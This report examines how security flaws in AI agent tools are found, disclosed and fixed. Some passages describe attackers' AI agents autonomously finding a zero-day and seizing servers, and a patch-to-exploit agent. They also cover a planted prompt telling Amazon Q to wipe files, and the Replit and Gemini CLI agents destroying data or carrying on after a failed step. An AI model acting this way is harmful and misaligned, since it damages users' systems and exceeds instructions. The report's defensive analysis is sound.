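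The Chinese companies are an imperfect comparison. They are much smaller, and Chinese law requires them to report flaws to a ministry within two days and limits what they can share abroad. They also had Chinese AI models, so the study estimates the advantage of a stronger model over weaker ones, not the effect of having AI at all. The study counts flaws in everything these companies make, from operating systems to network equipment, and has no separate figures for agent tools.

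The study detected no increase in attacks as more flaws were published. The number of flaws that attackers used stayed about the same, so their share of the total fell. Because exploited flaws are rare, the data could rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change.

### AI finders and the people who check their reports

In documented cases where AI systems found flaws in agent tools, people usually did part of the work. AISLE's OpenClaw credits, for example, belong to people's accounts. In the system built by Sun and colleagues, a conventional code analyser marks suspicious code, and a language model then tries to demonstrate each suspected flaw on a test copy of the server. The researchers reported the 106 flaws themselves. SCAN-MCP's confirmed findings include a flaw in a widely used server for controlling a web browser, which could have let a hostile website obtain files from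 the user's computer. The server's maker first told Zha and colleagues that the report was out of scope, and about two weeks later changed how the server handles uploaded files.

Zha and colleagues used a language model for the first part of this work, matching each tool to the code behind it. This cost about $0.007 per tool, or an estimated $631 for all 90,200 tools in their collection. But to confirm a report, an analyst had to install the server on an isolated machine, set up its dependencies and run the tools by hand.

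If the finder doesn't check a warning, the maintainer has to. Spending 15 minutes on each of Semgrep's 3,473 warnings about OpenClaw would take almost 870 hours, or about 22 working weeks, and at 12% precision about 3,000 of the warnings would be false alarms. Reports from people are probably more reliable than raw scanner output, but many people now submit what a model tells them without checking it.

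Few maintainers of agent tools seem to have published figures on the security reports they receive, so the evidence of a flood of reports is mostly indirect, such as GitHub's decision to split its bounty scheme. Valid reports also take time, because someone has to reproduce each flaw, fix it and write the advisory.

Large companies seem to be coping better, at least with the flaws that become public. The Glasswing study looked at 658 flaws that the Zero Day Initiative had reported to software makers. It found no sign that the companies with access had become slower at fixing them, and its data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But the data cover only flaws that the makers had fixed. Anthropic reported that its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still unpublished, while the study's estimate implies about 470 extra published flaws a month. Unless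 many of the 10,000 were duplicates or mistakes, there is probably a large backlog. A developer who maintains a connector alone would have far less capacity to work through such a backlog.

The programme may also have led researchers to send more reports to such developers. After the launch, outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' products reported 57% fewer flaws in those products and about two and a half times as many in the products of other companies outside China, though some of the fall may have begun before the launch. The study does not track which kinds of software these researchers moved to, but any who turned to agent tools would often have been reporting to volunteers.

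Finders can spare maintainers much of this work by sending only flaws they have demonstrated, as Sun and colleagues did. But real flaws may then go undisclosed until the finder confirms them. Zha and colleagues send only confirmed flaws to maintainers and directories, and they have tested just 150 of SCAN-MCP's 27,123 reports.

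## Flaws first noticed by attackers and users

Attackers keep their findings secret, so the public learns about them from incident reports, companies that monitor attacks and CISA's KEV catalogue. Attackers sometimes find a flaw before anyone else does. They also use published flaws against copies of a tool that nobody has updated. And they can plant harmful code in a tool themselves, in which case the finder is whoever notices it. News reports often call all three "exploitation", but attackers find the flaw only in the first case.

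### A zero-day that attackers' AI agents found

In a well-documented recent case, attackers were the first to find a flaw in MONAI Label, an open-source server that radiologists and researchers use to mark up medical scans with the help of AI models. MONAI Label is not an agent tool, because it doesn't let a language model act, but small teams run it themselves, as they do many agent tools, and nothing about the attackers' method was specific to medicine.

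On 10 September 2026, Amazon's threat intelligence team found an internet server that required no login. An attacker was using it to run Cairn, an open-source framework in which several AI agents work towards a goal. The server held a history of the attacker's prompts and the agents' actions. In *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, Greig (2026) reports that the attacker gave the agents the internet addresses of universities in East Asia and told them to "obtain shell access", meaning control of a command line on a target machine. The agents chose the methods themselves. Amazon links the attacker to China with moderate confidence, based on the language of the prompts, the time zone in the settings and the choice of targets.

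*Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) describes a campaign that ran for about 48 hours from 8 September and mostly failed. The agents spent 16 hours on one university's database, then tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords. Both attempts failed. They got in only when they reached a server running MONAI Label, which had a path traversal flaw in its upload feature. About 11 minutes passed between the agents' first look at the program and their first file written outside the permitted folder. The 11 minutes reported in headlines excludes the failed attempts and the later session in which the agents took full control of the machine.

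Amazon is highly confident that the flaw was a zero-day because it found no fix, bug report, advisory or database entry that mentioned it. That rules out public knowledge, but another attacker could have known about the flaw without disclosing it. Greig also writes that the attacker used the flaw to breach a second university, though The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that Amazon believes this but has not confirmed it.

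Amazon told MONAI Label's developers about the flaw and worked with a government partner to warn the universities. It could do so only because the attacker had left the control server open, and a more careful attacker with the same agents might still be using the flaw today.

The developers had some warning that their code was prone to this mistake. NIST's *CVE-2026-21851* (2026), published in January, records a path traversal flaw in MONAI, the larger library from the same project. MONAI Label is a separate program, so correcting the library did not fix it. Searching MONAI Label for the same class of mistake might have found its flaw eight months before the attackers did.

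### When MONAI Label's users could install a fix

Greig wrote on 20 November that the developers had fixed the flaw, and The Hacker News wrote a day later that there was no fixed version to install. Both were right at the time, because the developers had corrected the source code but had not released a new version. Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026) gives the later dates from the project's release notes.

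| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September | The attacker's campaign begins |
| 10 September | Amazon finds the attacker's server |
| 19 October | The developers merge a fix into the public source code |
| 18 November | They publish an advisory, with no fixed version to install |
| 20 November | Amazon publishes its account, and the CVE record appears |
| 22 November | The developers release version 0.8.6, which contains the fix |
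| 23 November | CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue |
| 25 November | Version 0.8.8 fixes two more critical flaws |

The fix was publicly visible for 34 days before ordinary users could install it, and for the last four of those days a published advisory also described the flaw. The newest release during that time was 0.8.5, from 2024.

Many of these servers may still be out of date. Suriq points out that research groups often run MONAI Label on their own workstations, where the central IT department doesn't manage updates. The program requires no login by default, although its documentation says not to put it on the open internet. CISA's 26 November deadline to act binds only US federal civilian agencies, according to Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026). Installing version 0.8.6 doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside, so CISA also told agencies to check for earlier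 break-ins.

The KEV listing came three days after the CVE record, which is within the usual range, but attackers had been using this flaw for ten weeks before the record existed.

### Langflow and Flowise

Records of attacks on agent tools themselves are easier to find when somebody has already published the flaw. Langflow and Flowise, two open-source programs for building AI agents that teams usually run on servers, each had a critical flaw that let an attacker run code on the server. Attackers began targeting one flaw within a day, while the other seems to have gone unused for more than six months.

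Langflow's developers published their advisory for CVE-2026-33017 on 17 March 2026. Sysdig (2026), a company that monitors cloud systems for attacks, saw the first attempts within 20 hours. Nobody had yet published a demonstration of the attack, so Sysdig concludes that the attackers worked from the advisory's description. They then stole keys from the servers they reached. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on 25 March and gave agencies until 8 April to address it, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026). Attackers had used another Langflow flaw, CVE-2025-3248, in 2025, so some of them probably knew the program and where to find copies of it.

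Kim SooHyun, an outside researcher, found and reported the Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528, according to SC Media's *Active exploitation of max severity Flowise bug threatens broad compromise*. Flowise fixed it in version 3.0.6 in September 2025. VulnCheck saw the first attack on its decoys, systems that it puts online for attackers to find, in early April 2026. The activity came from a single address on the Starlink satellite network, according to Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution*. VulnCheck announced it under the label "KEV", which refers to the company's own list of exploited flaws, not CISA's.

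One possible reason for the difference is that the Langflow attack needed no account, while the Flowise attack needed an API token, a kind of password for programs. But VulnCheck may have missed earlier attacks, since its decoys detect only attackers who happen to try them.

The size of the risk is uncertain too. VulnCheck counted between 12,000 and 15,000 Flowise servers reachable from the internet, and SC Media wrote that more than 12,000 could be compromised. But SecurityWeek reported that it was unclear how many still ran a vulnerable version.

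The Langflow case gives some support to vendors who worry that advisories help attackers. But a vaguer advisory would protect users only if attackers couldn't get the same information from the corrected code, and they increasingly can.

### Whether disclosure embargoes still work

Developers call the period of secrecy in coordinated disclosure an embargo. It protects users as long as nobody leaks the flaw and no attacker finds it independently. In 2026 some open-source maintainers began to doubt that they could still rely on either condition.

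Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates flaw reports for several large open-source projects, asked other maintainers in April about embargoes on flaws found with language models, on a mailing list archived by Openwall (2026). Stanley was tempted to assume that if one person had found a flaw this way, others could easily do the same, which would make an embargo pointless. Stanley also complained in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that a flood of reports was overwhelming the process, and that handling them all in private made this worse. Another message on the list named the Linux kernel and three widely used DNS servers, the programs that look up internet addresses, as projects whose maintainers seemed to agree.

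Stanley (2026) raised a decent objection the next day. Public AI services were slow and expensive, so calling a flaw easy to find with one is a bit like saying that anybody can find any flaw given enough time and money. The objection is stronger for larger programs. Cairn's agents needed 11 minutes with MONAI Label's upload feature, and many MCP servers are small, but searching the whole Linux kernel costs far more. Stanley ended with a compromise, advising colleagues to avoid embargoes unless necessary and to be careful about using shared AI services to prepare a secret fix.

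Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, made the argument that drew the most attention. He published it in August, and InfoQ covered it in October. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Madhavapeddy shared a patch for discussion, and within about ten minutes his website was receiving probes for the kind of flaw it fixed. He had expected to have a few days, and he concluded that automated watchers were following public code repositories. In a separate test, his own AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of it. Claude Fable refused the task and he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one company's safeguards made little difference.

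The ten-minute gap is suggestive but isn't proof, because attackers probe websites for path traversal all the time, and a probe soon after a patch could be a coincidence. The demonstration with his own agents is better evidence because it didn't depend on guessing what a stranger was doing.

An embargo can also fail in an older way, through a leak, as happened with the PHP flaw that three parties reported within six weeks. According to a timeline that Willison (2026) quotes, researchers at the security company Wiz found the flaw with AI models on 19 August and reported it on 24 August. PHP's team acknowledged the report on 21 September and released the fix on 21 October. Exploits were circulating the night before the release because somebody had leaked the details. AI shortened the search, but the details still had to stay secret for 58 days, including 28 before the team acknowledged the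 report.

Google's November report has firmer evidence of how attackers use published fixes. Google's researchers found a program called exploit_agent on an attacker's exposed server, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026). The program used several language models to compare popular web applications before and after each security update, work out what the update had fixed, write an attack and launch it, all without a human. Two months earlier, Google had reported seeing no fully autonomous attacks of this kind. It now suggests that attackers may get more from known flaws than from hunting for zero-days, because an update narrows down where to look.

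The targets in Google's case were mostly French media, entertainment and education sites, and Riley mentions no agent tools. The broader records also show no general fall in the time from disclosure to attack, at least up to mid-July. AI can turn a public fix into an attack very quickly, but nobody has yet shown that attackers do this with most flaws.

There is therefore a stronger case for closing the gap between publishing a fix's code and releasing an installable version than for dropping embargoes altogether. That gap was 34 days for MONAI Label and four for the Claude Code sandbox. Maintainers can avoid it by preparing the fix in private and publishing the code, the package and the advisory together, but many of them don't have time to do this. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and then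 more than 40 in a single month. About three quarters contained something worth looking at, so he could not ignore them. GitHub was also taking three to four weeks to assign a CVE number, up from two or three days, so he had to release fixes without one.

### Planted code and the people who notice it

An attacker who can get planted code to users doesn't need to find a mistake in the tool. In July 2025 a hacker got a change into Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, through its extension for the VS Code editor. The change contained instructions for the assistant to wipe the user's files and disrupt their Amazon cloud services. *AI coding tools exploded in 2025* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that the altered version passed Amazon's checks and was available for two days. Amazon said it affected no customer's resources, and its security bulletin said a mistake in the planted code had stopped it from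 running.

The hacker wanted the change to become known, and reportedly made it to expose Amazon's "security theater". The news site 404 Media published the story after hearing from the hacker. Amazon's own checks had missed the change, and its bulletin credits security researchers with reporting it. Amazon described the incident as an attempt to exploit "a known issue in two open-source repositories", without saying how long it had known. A hacker who wanted to steal passwords quietly would not have contacted a journalist, and the incident could have lasted much longer than two days.

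Most planted code comes from people who want to stay hidden. They upload it to public registries where users and agents download packages and add-ons, often under a name similar to that of a trusted product.

| Case | What the code did | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Fake extension for the Cursor code editor, 2025 | Emptied a cryptocurrency wallet | The victim, Ethereum developer Zak Cole |
| postmark-mcp, an MCP server on npm, September 2025 | Sent the author a copy of every email | Koi Security, a company that checks add-ons |
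| Skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, February 2026 | Mostly led users to install password-stealing software | Koi Security |
| LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models, March 2026 | Stole passwords and keys | Callum McMahon, a developer whose computer had run out of memory |

The postmark-mcp package worked properly for 15 versions before its author added a line that copied emails. Checking the code at the start would have revealed nothing wrong, and users who updated promptly got the harmful version sooner. Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 of them malicious, about 12%. Of these, 335 seemed to belong to one campaign, so the 12% figure is a poor measure of how many people were uploading harmful skills.

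McMahon noticed the LiteLLM attack only because of a bug in the planted code. An MCP plug-in in his code editor had installed the library without his asking, and the bug made the code start copies of itself until the machine stopped responding. Cole did not find out until after losing the money. Users tend to notice planted code when it is badly written or has already done damage, while companies like Koi Security can find it earlier by comparing what each version of a package does. Koi Security sells that service, but other people could examine the packages it named.

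Projects have no fix to pass on for this kind of flaw. Registries can remove the package, but users have to delete their copies and change any password the code could reach, because an update alone won't undo the theft.

### Users and makers

Users of agent tools also run into mistakes that no attacker caused. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the assistant carried on as though it had worked, and each file it moved overwrote the one before. Gupta reported this in the project's public issue tracker. That month the investor Jason Lemkin wrote on social media that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would keep test databases separate from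 live ones.

Both cases look like what OWASP calls excessive agency, the largest clearly defined category that Shifat and colleagues found in their sample of advisories. But Gupta and Lemkin described them as accidents, in a bug report and a series of posts, and accidents rarely get a CVE number. The makers could act on these reports, but developers of another coding assistant with the same weakness would have had to find them on their own, since there was no advisory for a scanner to match.

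Users are good at noticing what a tool does to their own work, but they are unlikely to notice a flaw that lets one customer see another's data, because nothing on their screen looks wrong. The tool's maker is more likely to find that kind of flaw. In June 2025 the work-management company Asana discovered that a bug in its new MCP server could show customers information from other organisations. It took the server offline for almost two weeks and warned roughly 1,000 customers. Because Asana runs the server itself, it could fix the flaw for everyone at once, and could have done so without telling anyone.

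Anthropic was quieter about the Claude Code sandbox, which it says its own staff fixed before Guan's report arrived. Outsiders cannot know how many other makers fix flaws quietly. Software makers in general published many more flaws in their own products in 2026, but there is no separate figure for agent tools.

### What attack monitoring misses

Langflow, Flowise and MONAI Label are all servers, and attacks on servers are the ones monitoring companies are most likely to see. These companies learn about attacks mainly by watching their customers' servers and by putting decoys online. An attacker who scans the internet for Flowise will sooner or later reach a decoy that looks like it, and the company can record what happens.

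Coding assistants and most connectors run on personal machines, which strangers can't reach by scanning. Attacks on them come through a web page, an email, a package or a hostile server that the user's program connects to. To exploit the flaw in mcp-remote, an attacker ran a hostile server and waited for victims to connect, so a decoy that also waits for connections would never detect the attack. CISA's entry of "none" for known attacks on mcp-remote is therefore weak evidence that there were none. Researchers have built decoys that visit suspicious websites, and similar decoys could connect to unknown MCP servers, but this takes more effort and covers only the servers they visit.

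CISA's KEV catalogue accepts only flaws that have a CVE number, reliable evidence of attacks and a clear action for users to take. Most of OpenClaw's early advisories had no CVE number, so CISA could not have listed those flaws even if attackers had been using them.

The best accounts of attackers at work also depend largely on luck. Amazon learned about the MONAI Label flaw, and Google about exploit_agent, because attackers had left their own servers open to the internet. These cases show in unusual detail what careless attackers can do with AI. There is no comparable record of what attackers who secure their servers have found, and those attackers are probably more skilled.

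## How fixes spread through packages and libraries

A fix is more likely to spread through package dependencies than by any other route, because registries, vulnerability databases and scanners all help. But several people still have to act, and any one of them may fail to.

The official MCP library for the TypeScript language is a useful example. Developers build MCP servers and clients on it so that they don't have to write the protocol's basic machinery themselves. In December 2025 its maintainers fixed a flaw that let hostile websites reach MCP servers on a visitor's own computer. For someone who uses a tool built on this library, the fix arrives in five steps:

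1. The library's maintainers release a corrected version on npm, in this case 1.24.0.
2. A database records which versions have the flaw. OSV's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) gives the range as everything before 1.24.0 and also lists nearly 70 affected versions one by one.
3. A scanner compares that range with the packages a project uses and alerts the project's developers if it finds a match.
4. The developers switch to the corrected library, check that nothing has broken and release a new version of their tool.
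5. The tool's users install the new version.

A library fix sometimes reaches a tool's users without any action by the tool's developers. Most projects accept a range of library versions, such as any 1.x release from 1.20 onwards. When someone installs such a tool for the first time, npm picks the newest library version in the range, so new users get the fix. People who installed the tool earlier keep the old library until they update or reinstall.

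### Where the chain breaks

Some projects pin each dependency to one exact version, which keeps a fix out until somebody updates the pinned version. Developers may hesitate to do that when the fix comes with many other changes. The Python MCP library got its protection against hostile websites in version 1.23.0. The release notes list 17 changes, many of them for a new edition of the MCP specification, and the security change comes last. A developer who wanted only that change had to take the other 16 as well.

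A program can also contain its own copy of a library, which users can't replace separately. Programs written in Rust usually work this way because the compiler builds the libraries into the finished program. According to *GHSA-FVH2-GM75-J4J7* (CVE Reports, 2026), users of dynoxide, a database program that contains the MCP library for Rust, needed a new release of dynoxide itself to get the library's fix. The dynoxide advisory appeared on 18 May 2026, 12 days after GitHub's advisory for the library.

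Companies that distribute other people's software have the same job on a larger scale. OSV's *CVE-2026-34742* (2026), which covers the same weakness in the Go library, links to 17 further notices from distributors, including the Linux project openSUSE. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, tracks the Python flaw on its own page, *CVE-2025-66416*, and offers no workaround that meets its standards. If a distributor published nothing, its customers would have to find out for themselves which library versions its products contain.

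Scanners can only report flaws that are in the databases they use. Snyk had an entry for the TypeScript flaw, *Insecure Default Initialization of Resource Affecting @modelcontextprotocol/sdk package, versions <1.24.0* (2025), one day after its disclosure. The Python flaw became public on the same day, but the Python community's own database didn't add it until 7 July 2026, seven months later, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1617* (2026). Go's database took 12 weeks to add the Go flaw, and the entry, OSV's *GO-2026-5771* (2026), is still marked as unreviewed. GitHub had published advisories for the Python and Go flaws long before these databases added them, so two developers with the same code could get different results from different scanners.

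### Hostile websites and the official MCP libraries

Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data. In DNS rebinding, a hostile site gets around this by making the browser treat a program on the visitor's computer as part of the site. If that program is an MCP server that accepts web requests without a login, the site can use the server's tools, for example to read files. The flaw doesn't affect servers that an assistant starts and talks to directly, without web requests.

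The protection is a short check. Each web request names the host it is meant for, and the server refuses any request that names a host other than the local machine. The TypeScript and Python libraries already had this check, but developers had to turn it on. The December releases turned it on by default for some servers, as GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) and *CVE-2025-66416* (2025) explain. Advisories for Go, Rust and Ruby followed over the next eight months, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-34742* (2026), OSV's *GHSA-89vp-x53w-74fx* (2026) and GitLab's *CVE-2026-63118* (2026).

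| Library | Corrected version | Advisory | Servers that get the check by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 1.24.0 | 2 December 2025 | Those built with one particular helper function, when they run on the local machine |
| Python | 1.23.0 | 2 December 2025 | Those built with FastMCP, the library's simpler interface, when they run on the local machine |
| Go | 1.4.0 | 1 April 2026 | Those using the library's standard web handlers, when they run on the local machine |
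| Rust | 1.4.0 | 6 May 2026 | All that use the library's web connection |
| Ruby | 0.23.0 | 30 July 2026 | Not stated |

The Rust maintainers released their fix on 9 April, 27 days before the advisory. Before version 1.0.0, the Java library did not check where requests came from, although the security company Mondoo notes that the MCP specification already required servers to do so.

A TypeScript server's library version is a poor guide to its safety. A scanner that relies on version numbers will flag any server on a library older than 1.24.0, including servers that never accept web requests and so aren't at risk. It will miss a server on 1.24.0 whose developer set up the web connection by hand and never added the check. Python's default helps unmaintained tools more. An unmaintained FastMCP server that accepts library version 1.23.0 gets the check when someone installs it afresh and runs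 it locally, unless the server's own code turns it off.

The Rust maintainers chose the strictest default. Their list of permitted hosts contains only the local machine, so a public server rejects its visitors until the operator adds its address or turns the check off. The developers of MCP Toolbox for Databases, a separate program that connects assistants to databases, chose to allow every host by default. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-11624* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, they added a setting for permitted hosts in version 0.25.0 but left it open so that existing set-ups would keep working. The program prints a warning when it starts. A strict default causes more complaints, but it protects people who never see a warning or an advisory.

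The Ruby advisory came 240 days after the ones for TypeScript and Python. During that time, anyone could read the December advisories and look for the same gap in the other libraries. The delay seems to have affected relatively few servers, however. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that JavaScript (which appears to include TypeScript) and Python accounted for 93% of the MCP servers it analysed, while Go, Java and Rust together made up less than 7%.

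### LangChain's paired advisories

LangChain's developers handled a flaw in two programming languages at once. Their framework can save objects such as prompts and messages as text and reload them later, using a special label to recognise its own objects. The saving code did not treat that label differently when it appeared in ordinary data, so text from a stranger, or from a model a stranger had manipulated, could be loaded as a trusted object. In some programs, this could expose secret keys.

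On 23 December 2025 LangChain published separate advisories for Python (CVE-2025-68664) and JavaScript (CVE-2025-68665), each under the package name that scanners for that language look for. The two languages needed separate records because version 0.3.80 of the core package has the fix in JavaScript but still has the flaw in Python, where the fix came in 0.3.81.

LangChain also released the fix for both the current and older generations of its software, as versions 1.2.5 and 0.3.81 for Python. Projects that accept only 0.3 releases could therefore get the fix without moving to version 1, which would have meant changing more of their code. Some programs still needed changes, because the fixed versions load fewer kinds of object by default and no longer fetch secret keys automatically.

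### What the marketplaces contain

Alerts don't help if nobody maintains the project that receives them. To find out what MCP marketplaces offer, Guo and colleagues collected listings from six of them between July and September 2025. They removed duplicates, then used fixed rules to discard empty placeholders, unchanged copies of other projects, templates and projects without working code. They discarded 8,890 of 16,950 servers, or 52%. They then analysed the remaining 8,401 projects, made up of 8,060 servers and 341 clients. Totals differ slightly between parts of the paper, but the discarded share is always just over half.

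Guo and colleagues checked 500 entries by hand and found that the rules had correctly identified invalid servers 93.5% of the time. The share of listed servers that passed varied widely between marketplaces, with 43% passing on MCP.so and 26% on MCP Market. Many of the discarded entries probably have few users, so they do more to inflate the apparent size of the ecosystem than to put people at risk.

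Their figures on neglect are less reliable. They report that 41% of the remaining servers had been updated within 90 days and 22% had been inactive for more than a year. But MCP was less than ten months old when data collection ended, so a server written for it could not have been inactive that long. The 22% may include older projects that added MCP support elsewhere or that the marketplaces listed by mistake.

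Kraishan's 2026 census of the official MCP registry covers 21,643 servers with 72,606 published versions. Half of the code repositories had changed in the 16 days before the August snapshot. The registry's records began only in September 2025, so most of its servers were new, and it is too early to know how many of their developers will still be responding to alerts in a few years.

### Automatic updates and changes under the same name

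Frequent updates have their own risk, because a user who installs every update also accepts changes that nobody has reviewed. Kraishan found that 40.6% of the 8,900 servers with more than one version had at least one "silent" change, where the identifiers stayed the same but the description or the destination changed.

That share consists mostly of reworded descriptions. Any change of description counts as silent, even a corrected typo, and 36.4% of the servers had one. The more worrying changes are in the 370 servers (4.2%) that developers moved to a different internet host under the same registry name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but an assistant that connects to the server gets no notice of the change, and the registry has no way to distinguish a routine move from a hostile takeover.

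Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding in Kraishan's scan. Kraishan attributes both to careless development. If so, frequent silent changes could be an easy-to-check warning sign that doesn't require access to the code, though the scan's errors make the link less certain.

Kraishan recommends that clients record a server's host and the exact contents of its package when a user first installs it, then alert the user if either changes. The registry could also require users to agree again when a server moves to a new host. These measures would make it harder to introduce a harmful change unnoticed, but would also add a step before each legitimate fix. Kraishan's scanner counts a dependency with no version limit as a weakness, although a new installation of such a server picks up every fix.

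The planted code in postmark-mcp and the attacks on Langflow showed that both risks are real for agent tools. One reasonable compromise is to install security fixes immediately and delay other updates for a few days, so that somebody has time to notice planted code. This works only if the maker labels its security fixes. The Claude Code sandbox fix had no advisory, so a company following this rule would have delayed it.

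Customers of a remote server such as Asana's have no such choice, because they get every change its operator makes along with the fixes.

### The archived Postgres server

In November 2024, Anthropic published an MCP server meant to give AI assistants read-only access to a PostgreSQL database. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes an injection flaw that let a query escape the read-only mode and alter or delete data. The fix makes the server accept only one database command per request and discard the connection afterwards. Datadog also recommends giving the server a database account with few permissions. On its own, this prevents the worst damage but doesn't stop one user from interfering with another's queries.

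An outside researcher reported the flaw through the HackerOne platform on 27 November 2024, eight days after the first release. A Datadog engineer who didn't know about that report sent another on 1 April 2025, with a fix attached. Eight days later the engineer sent the same fix to Zed Industries, which makes a code editor and maintains a fork of the server. Zed released a corrected package that day.

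Anthropic fixed its source code on 29 May 2025, six months after the first report, and archived the project the same day. It did not release the fixed version on npm or Docker Hub, a registry for ready-to-run software. When Datadog Security Labs published its post in August, people were still downloading the flawed npm package about 21,000 times a week and the Docker version about 1,000 times.

Monthly downloads of Anthropic's archived Postgres MCP server tripled from 100,059 in November 2025 to 312,391 five months later, according to Spencer Pauly's *Why is Anthropic's archived Postgres MCP server still getting 312k installs*. The page *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres* from Socket, a company that checks packages, lists 63,270 weekly downloads in spring 2026 and no new version for a year. As with mcp-remote, download counts don't measure how many people use the server.

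The package's set-up instructions tell users to run it by name without specifying a version, so a single corrected release would have protected every new user. Anthropic warns people not to rely on its archived servers, but that warning is on GitHub. Datadog describes the npm package as deprecated, while Pauly writes that its npm page gives no sign of this.

Anthropic has not provided a replacement. Its notice sends people to a collection of maintained servers, but according to Pauly there are only seven, and none are for databases. Datadog suggested Zed's fork for anyone who couldn't stop using the original server. A later fork, described on the Pkg Stats page *pg-ro-mcp*, also fixes the flaw and cites Datadog's research. Both forks have different package names, so updating the original package doesn't install either one. Pauly recommends their own commercial product, QueryBear.

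Pauly lists many weaknesses in the old server, including its lack of time limits and its exposure of the database password to others on the same machine. But Pauly also writes that the read-only mode stops an agent from deleting tables, although Datadog had shown months earlier that it doesn't. Datadog's post gives no CVE number for the flaw, and a scanner that relies on CVE records would not have exposed the mistake.

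## How fixes reach forks and copied code

Zed fixed its fork of the Postgres server 50 days before Anthropic corrected the original, because a Datadog engineer had sent Zed the fix directly. Fork maintainers usually have to find upstream fixes themselves and copy them over. Package alerts rarely help, because a fork normally has its own name and version numbers.

### Why alerts stop at the original repository

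OSV can also look up single commits, which should work better for forks, but only for the commits they share with the original repository. OSV downloads the repository that a vulnerability record names and lists every commit between the one that introduced the flaw and the one that fixed it. Git, the system most projects use to record changes, calculates each commit's identifier from its contents and the history before it. A fork's early commits therefore have the same identifiers as the original's. Commits that the fork's developers add later have identifiers that don't exist in the original repository, so searching OSV for them finds nothing.

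Lefeuvre and colleagues illustrate this with QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, and PANDA, a tool for analysing software that began as a fork of QEMU. PANDA's developers have worked separately for more than a decade and rarely take changes from QEMU. PANDA inherited a serious flaw, CVE-2019-13164, that goes back to the first commit in QEMU's Git history. QEMU's developers eventually fixed it, but PANDA's developers did not take the fix. The vulnerability record covers only QEMU's repository, so anyone who looked up PANDA's latest commit would have found no warning.

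### Tracing flaws through 2.2 million forks

Lefeuvre and colleagues tried to close this gap by treating all public code as one shared history. They used Software Heritage, an archive with more than 5 billion commits from over 400 million projects. The archive stores each commit only once, however many repositories contain it, so the histories of QEMU and PANDA join at the commits they share. The method has four steps:

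1. Take from OSV the commit that introduced a flaw and the commit that fixed it. If the flaw was there from the start, use the project's first commit.
2. Follow the history forward from the introducing commit, through every repository that shares it, and label each later commit as vulnerable.
3. Remove the label from the fixing commit and everything descended from it. When two lines of development merge and one has the fix, count the result as fixed.
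4. Check the latest commit in each fork. If it still has the label, the fork may still have the flaw.

PANDA's commits descend from QEMU's first commit but not from the fix, so the method labels all of them, including those that exist only in PANDA.

A study of 7,162 repositories with at least one flaw in the OSV vulnerability database found 2.2 million forks containing at least one vulnerable commit that was missing from the original. The average was 432 such forks per repository, but the median was 5, so a few very popular projects account for most of the total. In 1.7 million forks, the latest commit still lacked a fix.

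Most of those 1.7 million are probably copies that somebody made to propose a change and then forgot. To find forks that people use, the researchers applied a series of filters, then checked what remained by hand.

| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Forks whose latest commit lacks a fix | 1.7 million |
| Those with more than 100 stars and more than 10 forks of their own | 1,364 forks |
| Severe flaws in forks that are still active | 1,040 pairs of a fork and a flaw |
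| Pairs where the fork still has all the files that the fix changed | 586 pairs, in 86 forks |
| Pairs with a precise record of the fix, and no sign that the fork had copied it | 195 pairs, in 41 forks |
| Pairs where a researcher read the code and found the fix missing | 135 pairs |

The method's precision was therefore 135/195, or 0.69, but that figure depends on a check that the prototype could not yet run across the whole archive. Developers often copy a single fix into a fork without the original's other changes, which Git calls cherry-picking. The copied fix gets a new identifier, and the prototype recognised it only if Git had added a note about where it came from. For the sample, the researchers also compared the code changes, which caught copies without a note. Without this check, precision fell to 0.41, which implies that the prototype had wrongly flagged more than 100 pairs where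 the fork already had the fix.

They then wrote to the maintainers, leaving out eight pairs in forks that were deprecated or never meant for real use. Of the 13 replies, nine confirmed the flaw and four said the fork was not vulnerable. That is also a rate of 0.69, but it doesn't independently confirm the first one, because the maintainers judged only pairs the researchers had already accepted. If maintainers rejected the remaining accepted pairs at the same rate, the precision over all 195 would be nearer 0.48, though 13 replies are too few to be sure.

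Some of the difference arises because the study counts a fork as vulnerable whenever a known fix is missing. The maintainer of a Linux fork for Sony's Xperia phones pointed out that flaws specific to x86, the processor family in most PCs, don't affect phones with a different processor, even though the code is still in the fork. Within days, the Xperia team fixed two flaws that did apply. Most of the others who replied accepted that their fork was vulnerable but said they lacked the people to fix it, so better alerts would have helped them less than they would have helped the Xperia team.

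The 1.7 million figure is a poor measure of danger to users, since fewer than one in a thousand of those forks passed the popularity filter. There is also no way to estimate from the study how many vulnerable forks it missed. It had no access to private code, and it counted a merge as fixed even if a developer discarded the fix while resolving a conflict between the two versions.

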